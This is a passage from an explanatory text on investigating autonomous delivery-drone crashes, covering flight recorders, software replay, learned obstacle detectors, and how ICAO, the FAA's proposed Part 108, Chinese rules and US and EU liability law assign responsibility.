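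The supervisor had almost no time to intervene. If the cable was 4 metres above the drone and the drone climbed at 2 metres per second, the collision came two seconds after the climb began. A person could have helped more by checking the yard for cables before Amazon accepted it as a delivery site.

An MK30 had already clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, as it climbed away from a delivery. The collision damaged its propellers, but it made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone uses its own sensors to find a clear spot and lands there. Amazon reported the event to the FAA, which opened an inquiry. The NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, which is normal when a cable is broken and no one is hurt. The NTSB therefore never examined whether the software had detected the cable, which is the most important question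 in the Michigan case a year later. Another MK30 flew into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in early 2026, and according to FLYING, Amazon investigated that crash internally.

### Why the pictures are gone

To find out whether the Michigan drone's cameras captured the cable, an investigator would want the pictures themselves. These take up far more space than the measurements in a conventional flight data recorder. An airliner's recorder might store 1,024 words of 12 bits each second. In 25 hours that comes to

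1,024 × 12 ÷ 8 × 90,000 ≈ 138 million bytes, or 138 MB

Now suppose that a drone has four high-definition cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second with three bytes for every pixel. In one hour they produce

1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 × 4 × 3,600 ≈ 2.7 trillion bytes, or 2.7 TB

These cameras would fill the airliner's recorder in less than a fifth of a second, so drone software normally analyses each picture in flight, stores a short conclusion such as "no obstacle within 30 metres", and discards the picture. If the conclusion was wrong, the log won't include the picture that would explain the error.

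Compressing the video to 10 megabits per second for each camera would reduce the data from all four to about 18 GB an hour, which fits on a cheap memory card. A person watching the compressed video could probably tell whether there was a crane ahead. But compression discards fine detail, such as a cable one or two pixels wide. The flight software might also produce a different result from the compressed pictures than it did from the originals.

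The drone could also keep only the last 30 seconds in full and overwrite everything older, which would take about 22 GB. Those 30 seconds would have covered the approach to the crane and the climb into the cable. The drone would have to write the data to permanent memory continuously, because it might not have power after the impact. Both drones at Tolleson lost their batteries when they crashed. The first one's data ended about 150 feet short of the crane's position, which at cruising speed is at most a second and a half before the impact. The exact time depends on how far the boom leaned towards the drone.

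### Running the flight again

Investigators who have the original sensor data can try replaying it through the flight software on the ground to check whether the software makes the same decision. They can then change one thing at a time and see whether the decision changes.

They need the exact version of the software to do this. Suppose a lidar measures the strength of each reflection on a scale from 0 to 100, and the old software ignored anything weaker than 50. An update lowers the limit to 20 so that the drone can detect dark ground. A raindrop 30 centimetres below the sensor then returns a reflection of 30. The old version ignores it and keeps searching for the ground, while the new version calculates a height of 30 centimetres and may register a landing. These numbers are invented, but an investigator could use the same kind of comparison to prove that an update caused a shutdown like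 the ones at Pendleton, because the reflection is the same in both runs and only the software can account for the difference.

Amazon had changed its height-sensing software again by March 2025. Anyone repeating the comparison later would need the December version, the one before it and the tools to run them, which probably only the manufacturer has. The Watchkeeper investigators had the same problem with access, as they could read Elbit's specification only under supervision.

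The inputs have to be exact as well. A drone estimates its height by combining recent lidar readings with satellite positions, air pressure and its own motion, so a replay that starts in the wrong state can go wrong even if the last reading is correct. The replay also needs that drone's settings and calibration, and the readings in the order they arrived. Some processors add up the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last decimal places. This is usually harmless, but it can reverse a decision that was close to a limit. If a replay does not reproduce the original shutdown, investigators cannot rely on it to test a repair.

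### When nobody wrote the rule

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. Software that recognises obstacles in pictures usually contains one. Learned components are harder to investigate than the Watchkeeper's landing logic, where investigators could put the recorded motion into a written formula and see why the software had registered a touchdown.

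A neural network, the usual kind of learned component, multiplies and adds pixel values using millions of numbers adjusted during training. Suppose such a network processed an image of the Michigan cable and gave a 0.08 probability of an obstacle, and the software treated anything below 0.5 as clear. The log would contain 0.08, and a perfect replay would produce it again, but neither would explain why the output was not 0.9. The training pictures may have included few thin cables, or the sky behind this one may have been too bright. Investigators could read every number in the network without finding a faulty line of code.

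They can still experiment on the network by making the cable thicker in the picture, darkening the sky or removing the house behind it, and watching how the probability changes. If it rises to 0.9 when the cable is twice as thick, thickness is a good explanation. Heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the network, are less dependable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the trained numbers in networks with random ones and found that some popular methods still drew much the same map, so a convincing heat map may reveal more about the picture than about the network's decision.

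Testing the network on many other pictures can be more useful for attributing a crash than explaining a single answer. If it missed 300 of 1,000 thin cables but only 10 of 1,000 branches, the test would show that it was weak at detecting cables and that Amazon could have measured this before flying in a suburb with overhead lines. Investigators can often establish responsibility without learning why the network missed a particular cable, by finding out who chose the training pictures, who decided which tests were sufficient and who approved the neighbourhood.

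The touchdown decision in the December 2024 test at Pendleton may not have involved a learned component. The published cause refers only to a software update, and handwritten software can also misread lidar. Investigators should first establish whether a learned component was involved, because a fault in a handwritten rule is much easier to prove than one in a learned component.

### What a different drone would have done

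Blaming a design for a crash usually means claiming that a better design would have prevented it. Logs can support part of that claim but rarely all of it.

Nothing was touching the drone at 217 feet, so working squat switches would have stayed open and the old voting rule would have kept the motors running. But the log cannot show whether the drone would then have landed safely. The drone never flew lower under power, so the log contains no lidar readings from the rest of the approach. If the false readings had continued, the software might have made another mistake closer to the ground.

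The crane collision is harder to test this way. If investigators replay the flight with a better obstacle detector that orders a turn 200 metres before the boom, the pictures recorded after that point are of no use, because they were taken from a path the improved drone would not have followed. A simulator has to generate the new view, the wind and the drone's response to the turn. The result depends on how realistic the simulator is, and a company's own simulator may have the same blind spots as its drone. The BEA's simulation of flight 447 reached a similar limit after 49 seconds.

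| Question | Log of conclusions only | With the original sensor data | With the exact software as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the software register a landing in the air? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did rain cause the false height? | No | Probably | Probably |
| Did the update change the decision? | No | No | Yes, if the earlier version is also available |
| Was the cable visible in the pictures? | No | Yes | Yes |
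| Why did a learned component miss it? | No | No | Partly, through experiments |
| Would a different drone have landed safely? | No | No | Only with a simulator |

Here "yes" means that the evidence could answer the question.

### Recorders for software

Draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses part of this problem. *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) asks companies to record the operational data needed to explain, after a flight, how an AI system behaved and interacted with its user, and to provide a way to retrieve that data. It treats monitoring everyday safety and investigating accidents as separate purposes, which is sensible because monitoring can work with summaries from thousands of flights, while an investigation may need every detail of a few seconds.

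The requirement specifies a result and lets the company choose which measurements to record. A company whose software depends on cameras could not satisfy it by recording only speed and altitude. But the company has to decide before any accident which data will be needed to explain it. Engineers who trusted their lidar might well have considered the calculated height sufficient, which would have left the role of the rain at Pendleton in dispute. A regulator could test the company's choice by asking it to insert a hidden fault into a trial flight and having outsiders find the fault from the recording alone.

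The paper also covers only Levels 1 and 2, which are for AI that assists people or works with them. EASA reserves Level 3 for more advanced automation, and software that can stop the motors and leave everyone less than four seconds to react seems closer to that level. If that software contains no machine learning, the guidance does not apply to it at all.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor data and relevant internal state. They called it "ethical" because they considered such a record essential for working out why a robot had caused an accident and who was accountable. They modeled the proposal on aviation, which the public trusts partly because independent investigators examine its failures.

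An ethical black box that recorded the drone's internal state could have shown whether the software registered the landing in the February 2025 test before the drone took off again, and whether the pilot had sent any command. Investigators might then have left the pilot out of the findings, or had a good reason to include him. For the crane and the cable, the box's usefulness would depend on how much sensor data it kept, and continuous recording would produce 2.7 TB an hour. The 30-second store would be a reasonable compromise for sudden collisions, but not for a fault that develops slowly.

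Replay also requires a laboratory copy of the software, which a recorder does not contain. The recorder could store a hash of the program and its settings, like the one that could have verified the flight files at Orlando. The hash would prove which version was flying and stop a company from supplying a different one by mistake or on purpose. The company would still have to keep the program, and investigators would need a right to run it, which depends on the rules on recorders and disclosure.

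Some designers might want the flight recorder to store the software's reasons as well. This is easy for a handwritten rule, because the program can record which condition triggered it, but a learned component has no such condition to record. A second program could write a plausible explanation of each decision, but an investigator would need the original data to check whether the explanation matched the calculation.

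### Automated diagnosis

Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At that volume, a fault that occurs once in a million deliveries would occur 500 times a year. The NTSB already declines to investigate minor drone accidents, so software will have to do much of the diagnosis.

*From Control Model to Program: Investigating Robotic Aerial Vehicle Accidents with MAYDAY* (Kim et al., 2020) presents a system for tracing drone crashes to faulty code. An ordinary drone log records the aircraft's movements and the controller's targets, but not what happened inside the program. MAYDAY also records selected program steps during flight. After a crash, it looks for the first part of the control system that behaved abnormally, then traces the abnormal value back through the program to the code that produced it. In tests on ten accidents caused by real bugs in ArduPilot, a widely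 used open-source autopilot, MAYDAY located the causes accurately and added little to the drone's computing and storage needs.

Ten accidents are a small sample, and all of them had a bug to find. In practice an investigator does not know in advance that the software was to blame. Suppose that a tool detects 95 per cent of software faults but also blames the software in 5 per cent of crashes that had another cause. If software causes one crash in ten, the share of its accusations that are correct is

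0.1 × 0.95 ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

The tool would wrongly blame the software about a third of the time. These rates are invented, but testing a tool only on software faults cannot show how often it makes this mistake.

Flights with known faults of several kinds are therefore valuable. *ALFA: A Dataset for UAV Fault and Anomaly Detection* (Keipour et al., 2021) presents data from 47 autonomous flights of a small fixed-wing aircraft. The engine failed completely in 23 of them, and the others had faults in the control surfaces. Only 13 minutes of the data were recorded after a fault. The data are good for testing whether a program can recognise a dead engine or a stuck rudder, but little help with a misread lidar or a cable the aircraft fails to detect.

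A system like MAYDAY would work well for the December 2024 crashes because it could trace the shutdown to the false height and then to the code that the update had changed. Amazon would have to build it into the MK30 before a crash and give it access to the source code. It would be less useful in Michigan if a learned component missed the cable, since the trace would end at the network. At Tolleson it might find no fault in the program, because no code was responsible for the failure to use the seven minutes in which the second drone could have been kept on the ground.

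## American, international and Chinese rules: who answers for a flight without a pilot

When two of Amazon's drones hit the same crane, the main failure was probably in the company's procedures. Under traditional aviation law, regulators and courts look first to the pilot, who may have had no part in such a failure.

ICAO's standards for international flights, which have applied since 26 November 2026, call for a licensed remote pilot and a certified operator. In the United States, the FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, that would make a company responsible for low-altitude drone flights, and nobody would need a pilot's certificate. China has certified an air taxi that carries passengers with no pilot on board, while staff watch it from a command centre.

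### A licensed pilot for international flights

ICAO's standards are in Part IV of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that underlies international civil aviation. ICAO says an international flight needs a remote pilot licence, a certificate of airworthiness for the aircraft, and an operator certificate much like an airline's. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV* reported that about 15 panels and other expert groups took part in the consultation, and that the standards are meant for controlled airspace and aerodromes. Flights there must follow controllers' instructions, which is a good practical reason to keep a pilot.

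The remote pilot's licence has to come from the operator's country, according to the amended licensing standards in Hungary's official law database, Nemzeti Jogszabálytár. For crewed aircraft, the country where the aircraft is registered issues or validates the licence. The change makes sense because the operator's country already oversees the company that trains and employs the pilot, while the aircraft may be registered elsewhere.

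Under ICAO's rules of the air, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight whether or not they are handling the controls. A remote pilot therefore has the same responsibility however much of the flying the software does. ICAO's 2017 concept left out flights in which one pilot controls several aircraft, so under it a pilot answers for only one aircraft at a time.

Countries enforce flight rules themselves, because ICAO cannot punish anyone. Those that have signed the Chicago Convention agree to prosecute people who break their flight rules, and they can suspend a pilot's licence or an operator's certificate. After a failure, a national regulator can therefore act against the person, the company or both.

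Part IV of ICAO's *Annex 6* also covers equipment, flight documents and maintenance. Under another annex, the country where an accident happens must investigate it solely to prevent future ones, and any proceedings about blame should be separate. These rules also apply to uncrewed aircraft that have a design or operational approval.

Unmanned Airspace reported that ICAO was still finalising provisions for detecting and avoiding other traffic, command link procedures, and the interception of uncrewed aircraft. The Chicago Convention requires an aircraft without a pilot on board to have special permission from each country it flies over, so even a certified operator with a licensed pilot may have to negotiate each new route.

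### A company in the pilot's place

Part 108 would cover drones that fly beyond visual line of sight at or below 400 feet and weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists parcel delivery, farming, surveying and public safety among the permitted uses, but not carrying passengers, so Wisk's air taxi would need a different approval. A company with a small fleet and lower-risk flights would need a permit, while one with more aircraft, or with larger, heavier or faster ones, would need an operating certificate and a formal safety management system.

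The FAA would replace the pilot with two positions. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA certificate. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, companies would appoint coordinators only "as needed", so some flights might have no coordinator.

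*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes a shift of responsibility from the individual remote pilot to the company. A coordinator's powers would also be limited. The coordinator could presumably tell a drone to land or turn back, but could not fly it by hand. The FAA justifies this by pointing to the technology, saying that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (quoted by the drone news site DroneXL, 2025).

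The proposal sets no fixed ratio of aircraft to coordinators. By Nilsson's summary, a coordinator may supervise as many aircraft as they can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would evaluate plans to fly several drones case by case. Including emergencies is right, because in the Ames experiments, delays were longest when two aircraft needed a pilot at once. But a company could meet the wording with a test in which only one drone fails. The proposed permit for parcel delivery caps the company's fleet at 100 active aircraft but does not limit how many one person may watch.

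After a failure, the FAA could suspend the company's permit or certificate, but coordinators would have no certificate to suspend. This partly answers Elish's worry about the moral crumple zone, since the company that chose the software and the staffing would also be legally responsible. However, a coordinator whose only qualification is the employer's own training is in a weaker position to object to a flight they think is unsafe than a licensed pilot, who can refuse it and has a licence and a career to protect by doing so.

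### China's air taxi with no pilot

EHang, a Guangzhou company, makes the EH216-S, an electric aircraft with 16 propellers and two passenger seats. The passengers have no flight controls. The aircraft follows a preset route, and staff at a command centre monitor it over mobile phone networks.

The Civil Aviation Administration of China wrote special conditions for the EH216-S, because its ordinary rules were written for aircraft with a pilot on board, and certified the design in October 2023. In March 2025 it gave operating certificates to an EHang subsidiary and to a joint venture in Hefei, initially for services such as sightseeing. EHang says its centre can control the aircraft as well as monitor it. If so, the EH216-S is remotely piloted in ICAO's terms.

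China's national drone regulations, in force since January 2024, require a licence for anyone who controls a small, medium or large civil drone. The EH216-S can weigh about 620 kg at take-off, above the 150 kg threshold for the large class, so on a plain reading the staff who can send it commands need licences. EHang promotes the centre as a way to manage many aircraft at once, but when it announced the approvals it did not give the number of aircraft per person.

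The regulations give the main responsibility for safety to whoever organises the flight. China's Civil Code also makes the operator of a civil aircraft liable for harm it does to others, unless the victim caused the harm on purpose. This is the simplest of the three sets of rules for people on the ground, because someone hit by a falling EH216-S would not have to prove that a supervisor was careless or that the software was defective.

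| | ICAO, international flights | Part 108, as proposed | EHang in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can intervene | Remote pilot | Flight coordinator, where there is one, through high-level commands | Staff at the command centre |
| Qualification | Licence from the operator's country | Training by the company; no FAA certificate | Licence to control a large drone |
| Aircraft per person | One, in the 2017 concept | As many as the person can safely manage | No published figure |
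| Who faces penalties | Pilot and operator | Mainly the company | Mainly the organisation that runs the flight |
| Records and reports | Flight documents and maintenance records; a separate accident investigation | Flight path, staff on duty, faults; reports to the FAA of certain events | Identification data sent during flight; accident reports to the regulator |

### What a drone company would record and report

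For each flight under Part 108, an operator would record the date, time, duration, purpose, path, altitudes, landing places and the names of the staff assigned to it. It would also keep records of mechanical problems, maintenance and training. Manufacturers would keep their test data and the documents that track design changes.

The fact sheet does not list the commands a coordinator sent, the alarms they received or the drone's sensor readings. After a crash, an investigator could therefore look up who was on duty, but might not learn whether that person had any warning. The Nogales investigators could learn this because the ground station had saved such data.

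Storage is no excuse for leaving out commands and alarms. Suppose a station logs 100 events a minute and each takes up 100 bytes. In an eight-hour shift that comes to

100 × 100 × 480 = 4.8 million bytes

or roughly the size of one photograph. Sensor data take up far more space, and there the FAA would have to choose what companies should keep.

Part 108 would require operators to report more types of incident. Under the existing rule for small drones, a remote pilot has to report an accident only if it seriously injures someone, knocks them unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to other property. Part 108 would add unplanned and precautionary landings, loss of control or communication, and malfunctions that send a drone into an unauthorised area. These additions would clearly have covered the MK30 that clipped an internet cable in Waco and landed itself. Operators would also report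 each drone's total flight hours, which the FAA needs to calculate failure rates.

They would have to report a coordinator's successful intervention only if it ended in one of the listed events, so the FAA's data would miss most of these interventions, as accident counts do.

Some crashes might also fall outside the NTSB's definition of an accident, although any crash that causes death or serious injury counts. Until 2022 the NTSB counted damage to a drone as an accident only if the drone weighed at least 300 pounds. The NTSB's *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022) replaced the weight limit with a test based on airworthiness certification, because smaller drones were by then flying over populated areas. But Part 108 drones would not have traditional airworthiness certificates, since the FAA would accept the manufacturer's statement that they meet industry standards.

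If that acceptance does not count as an approval under the NTSB's rules, a Part 108 drone could hit a crane and be destroyed without the crash legally being an accident. The operator would still have to report the crash to the FAA, but might not have to preserve the wreckage and recordings for the NTSB, which operators must do after an accident. The NTSB or the FAA could settle the question with a one-sentence clarification.

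### What pilots, operators and manufacturers told the FAA

The official record of the proposal, FAA (2025), lists 1,025,014 comments, while DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) puts the number at over 3,000. Bulk submissions from campaigns may explain the difference.

Pilots' unions want flights to have a pilot again, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) has the support of a federation of 39 transport unions, the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO. The federation argues in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing "Beyond Visual Line of Sight"* (2025) that many of a pilot's duties, such as avoiding traffic and watching instruments, remain at least partly with people on the ground, who should therefore have equivalent training and certification. The FAA had asked whether five hours of supervised experience would be enough. The unions consider this too few and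 point to the 25-hour minimum in airline and charter flying. They also object to counting training flights, which never fully reproduce real operations.

Five hours is very little, and is the amount of training the Nogales pilot had received on the Predator B. But for the reasons Bainbridge gave, 25 hours of uneventful deliveries would probably do less good than 25 hours in a simulator practising unexpected failures. The unions' request for regular proficiency checks after training makes more sense.

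The training company Pilot Institute compared coordinators with airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. It commented that dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training, while Part 108 has no comparable standard test (DroneXL, 2025). Pilot Institute sells courses to drone pilots, so it would gain from a certificate requirement. Its comparison is still fair, and more useful than the one with airline captains, because dispatchers also share responsibility for aircraft they cannot fly. A standard test would let the FAA compare companies' training without requiring coordinators to learn to fly by hand.

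Many operators objected to the loss of manual control. According to DLA Piper, they argued that it removes human intervention as a last line of defence and would ground existing businesses that rely on skilled pilots. A counter-proposal by members of the drone industry on DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 but add a category of low-risk flights under a certificated remote pilot, who would fly by hand or use simple pre-programmed routes.

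There is evidence for both sides. Pilots saved the Peregrine and the Tekever AR5 by taking manual control from nearby, but the pilot of WK050 turned an automatic go-around into a crash. A separate category for low-risk flights is therefore a sensible compromise, as long as the pilot has a fast link and can see clearly what the drone is doing.

Operators also disliked having to get the FAA's approval for each area. The Drone Service Providers Alliance said this "effectively becomes another waiver system" and asked for criteria that companies could apply themselves. The operators have a point about delay, and an approval on paper would not have revealed the crane at Tolleson, which went up on the morning of the crash. Smaller companies and public safety agencies said that only large operators could afford the paperwork. Others wanted credit for precautions such as parachutes and fenced sites,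 because the FAA would judge risk mainly by population density.

The FAA would accept only drones made in the United States or in a country with a suitable airworthiness agreement, and no such agreement yet covers uncrewed aircraft. According to DLA Piper, manufacturers, police and fire services warned that this would exclude most of the drones now in use. The industry association AUVSI nevertheless welcomed a general rule in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, because the existing patchwork of waivers and exemptions had made it hard to expand. FLYING reported industry complaints that the security checks would cover too many employees.

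### Giving way to a drone the pilot cannot see

The strongest objections came from pilots of crewed aircraft and concerned who should give way. A Part 108 drone would yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B, a radio system that many light aircraft lack. In some places, an aircraft that did not broadcast would have to yield to the drone. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions around airports and heliports, in the busier kinds of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

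The drones themselves could not broadcast by ADS-B, so even a pilot with a receiver would not see them on it. Pilots' associations called this a "one-way visibility gap", according to DLA Piper. The drones would carry lights, but a small one is hard to spot. Suppose a helicopter at 50 metres per second meets a drone at 30 metres per second head-on, and the pilot first sees it 500 metres away. They have

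500 ÷ (50 + 30) ≈ 6 seconds

FAA guidance for pilots allows 12.5 seconds to recognise a collision course and get out of the way. Only the 500 metres is a guess, and even doubling it would leave no margin. The rule could put a helicopter pilot in the moral crumple zone by making them legally responsible for avoiding a drone they had no realistic chance of avoiding.

NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, suggested small, low-powered portable transmitters for aircraft without ADS-B, provided that everyone's equipment is compatible. This would help drones avoid crewed aircraft, but equipping everyone would take years, and a transmitter can fail. In January 2026, the FAA asked for further comments on the issue in a notice that reopened *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*.

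The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. Ryan reported that it was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. The final rule may therefore differ from the published proposal.

### Careless people and defective products

A regulator's penalties do not compensate injured people, who have to bring a civil claim, usually for negligence or product liability. In a negligence claim, they argue that a person or company caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. In a product liability claim, they argue that the product was defective, and the manufacturer can be liable even if it took reasonable care.

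American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of the accident it would prevent and *L* the loss if the accident happens. At Tolleson, the precaution would have been to hold the second drone after the first one disappeared. Suppose the hold costs $200 in late deliveries, one disappearance in 50 is due to something that would also bring down the next drone, and the second crash costs $100,000. Then *P* × *L* is $2,000, ten times the cost of waiting. With these invented figures, sending the second drone was negligent, and the claim would not depend on any fault in its software.

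Part 108 would remove the pilot, but injured people could still bring negligence claims. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the company would be liable for a coordinator's negligent mistake. The company can also be negligent itself, for instance by assigning one coordinator too many drones. That is harder to prove than a missed alarm, because the injured person has to show what a reasonable company would have done, and the industry has barely begun to establish that standard.

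Proving a defect is expensive too. Many American courts expect a person injured by a faulty design to show that a safer one was practical at the time. Someone injured by one of Amazon's drones at Pendleton could have pointed to the squat switches on the previous model. If the fault were in a learned component that missed a cable, the injured person would need experts to test the network and the manufacturer's cooperation to obtain it.

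### The European Union's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A drone that an operator bought in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules. The phrase "put into service" matters for companies such as Amazon that build drones for their own use and never sell them.

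The directive makes software a product, whether it comes inside a drone, as an update or from the cloud. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the safety that people are entitled to expect, including the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update that safety required. The change that shut off the motors at Pendleton would clearly fall under this rule.

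The rules on evidence may matter even more. An injured person who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect if:

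- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

In very technical cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. This could help someone hurt by a drone whose learned component missed a cable, since they would not have to explain why the component failed. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

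A log that never existed is harder to deal with, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company that recorded nothing, or had already overwritten the file, could argue that it withheld nothing. The injured person would then have to rely on an obvious malfunction or on the excessive difficulty of proving the claim. The disclosure rules also bind only the defendant in the product claim, usually the manufacturer, which leaves a gap if a separate company operates the drone and holds the log.

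Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to data or property that they do not use purely for work. If the Michigan crash had happened in Europe under these rules, the neighbour could have claimed for the garage, but the electricity company could not have claimed for its lines.

### One crash in Arizona and in Germany

Suppose a delivery drone's software wrongly detects a landing and stops the motors over a street. The drone falls on a cyclist, causing injuries that cost 400,000 dollars or euros. One company made the drone and another operates it. Twenty seconds before the motors stopped, the ground station showed a height warning. A command to climb might have prevented the shutdown, but the coordinator was dealing with another drone and did not respond.

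In Arizona, a jury divides the fault, and each defendant generally pays only its own share. If both logs survive, the jury can see the software error and the missed warning. It might assign 80 per cent of the fault to the manufacturer and 20 per cent to the operator, which is liable for its coordinator's conduct. On damages of $400,000, the manufacturer would then pay $320,000 and the operator $80,000.

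Now suppose the drone's memory card burned in the crash. The ground station's log still contains an unanswered warning with a time and a name beside it, while nothing shows that the software registered a landing. The jury might reverse its view and put 70 per cent on the operator, which then pays $280,000. The coordinator did exactly the same thing in both versions. Every percentage point of blame that moves from the drone to the coordinator saves the manufacturer $4,000, so its lawyers have a reason to dwell on the warning. (If one company were both manufacturer and operator, as Amazon is, it would pay the whole sum either way.)

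With no coordinator on the flight, the jury has no missed warning to consider. The cyclist has to prove that a reasonable operator would have had somebody watching, or persuade the jury that motors do not normally stop in mid-air unless the drone is defective. American courts allow that inference if the evidence makes other causes unlikely. But without the memory card, the cyclist may struggle to rule out a bird strike or poor maintenance, and could receive no compensation.

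The manufacturer's position would be different if it had received a copy of the log and lost it. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost data were unfavourable to the company only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. If the company was careless, the judge can order milder remedies.

In Germany, under the directive, the cyclist can claim the full €400,000 from the manufacturer. Motors that stop over a street are an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect even without the memory card. The coordinator's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the cyclist, though the manufacturer may be able to recover a share from the operator afterwards. The cyclist could also claim from the operator, because German aviation law makes the keeper of an aircraft liable for harm to people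 on the ground, up to a limit and without proof of fault.

| What survives | Arizona | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs | Manufacturer pays $320,000, operator $80,000 | Manufacturer owes €400,000 and may recover part from the operator |
| Ground station log only | Manufacturer pays $120,000, operator $280,000 | The same, but the manufacturer may recover more |
| No log, and no coordinator on duty | The cyclist may get nothing | Manufacturer probably still owes €400,000 |

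The jury's percentages are hypothetical, and a real jury might not be misled by the missing evidence. The German manufacturer could also avoid liability by proving that a bird had struck the drone. It would need the log to prove this, so it has a reason to fit a memory card that survives the crash.
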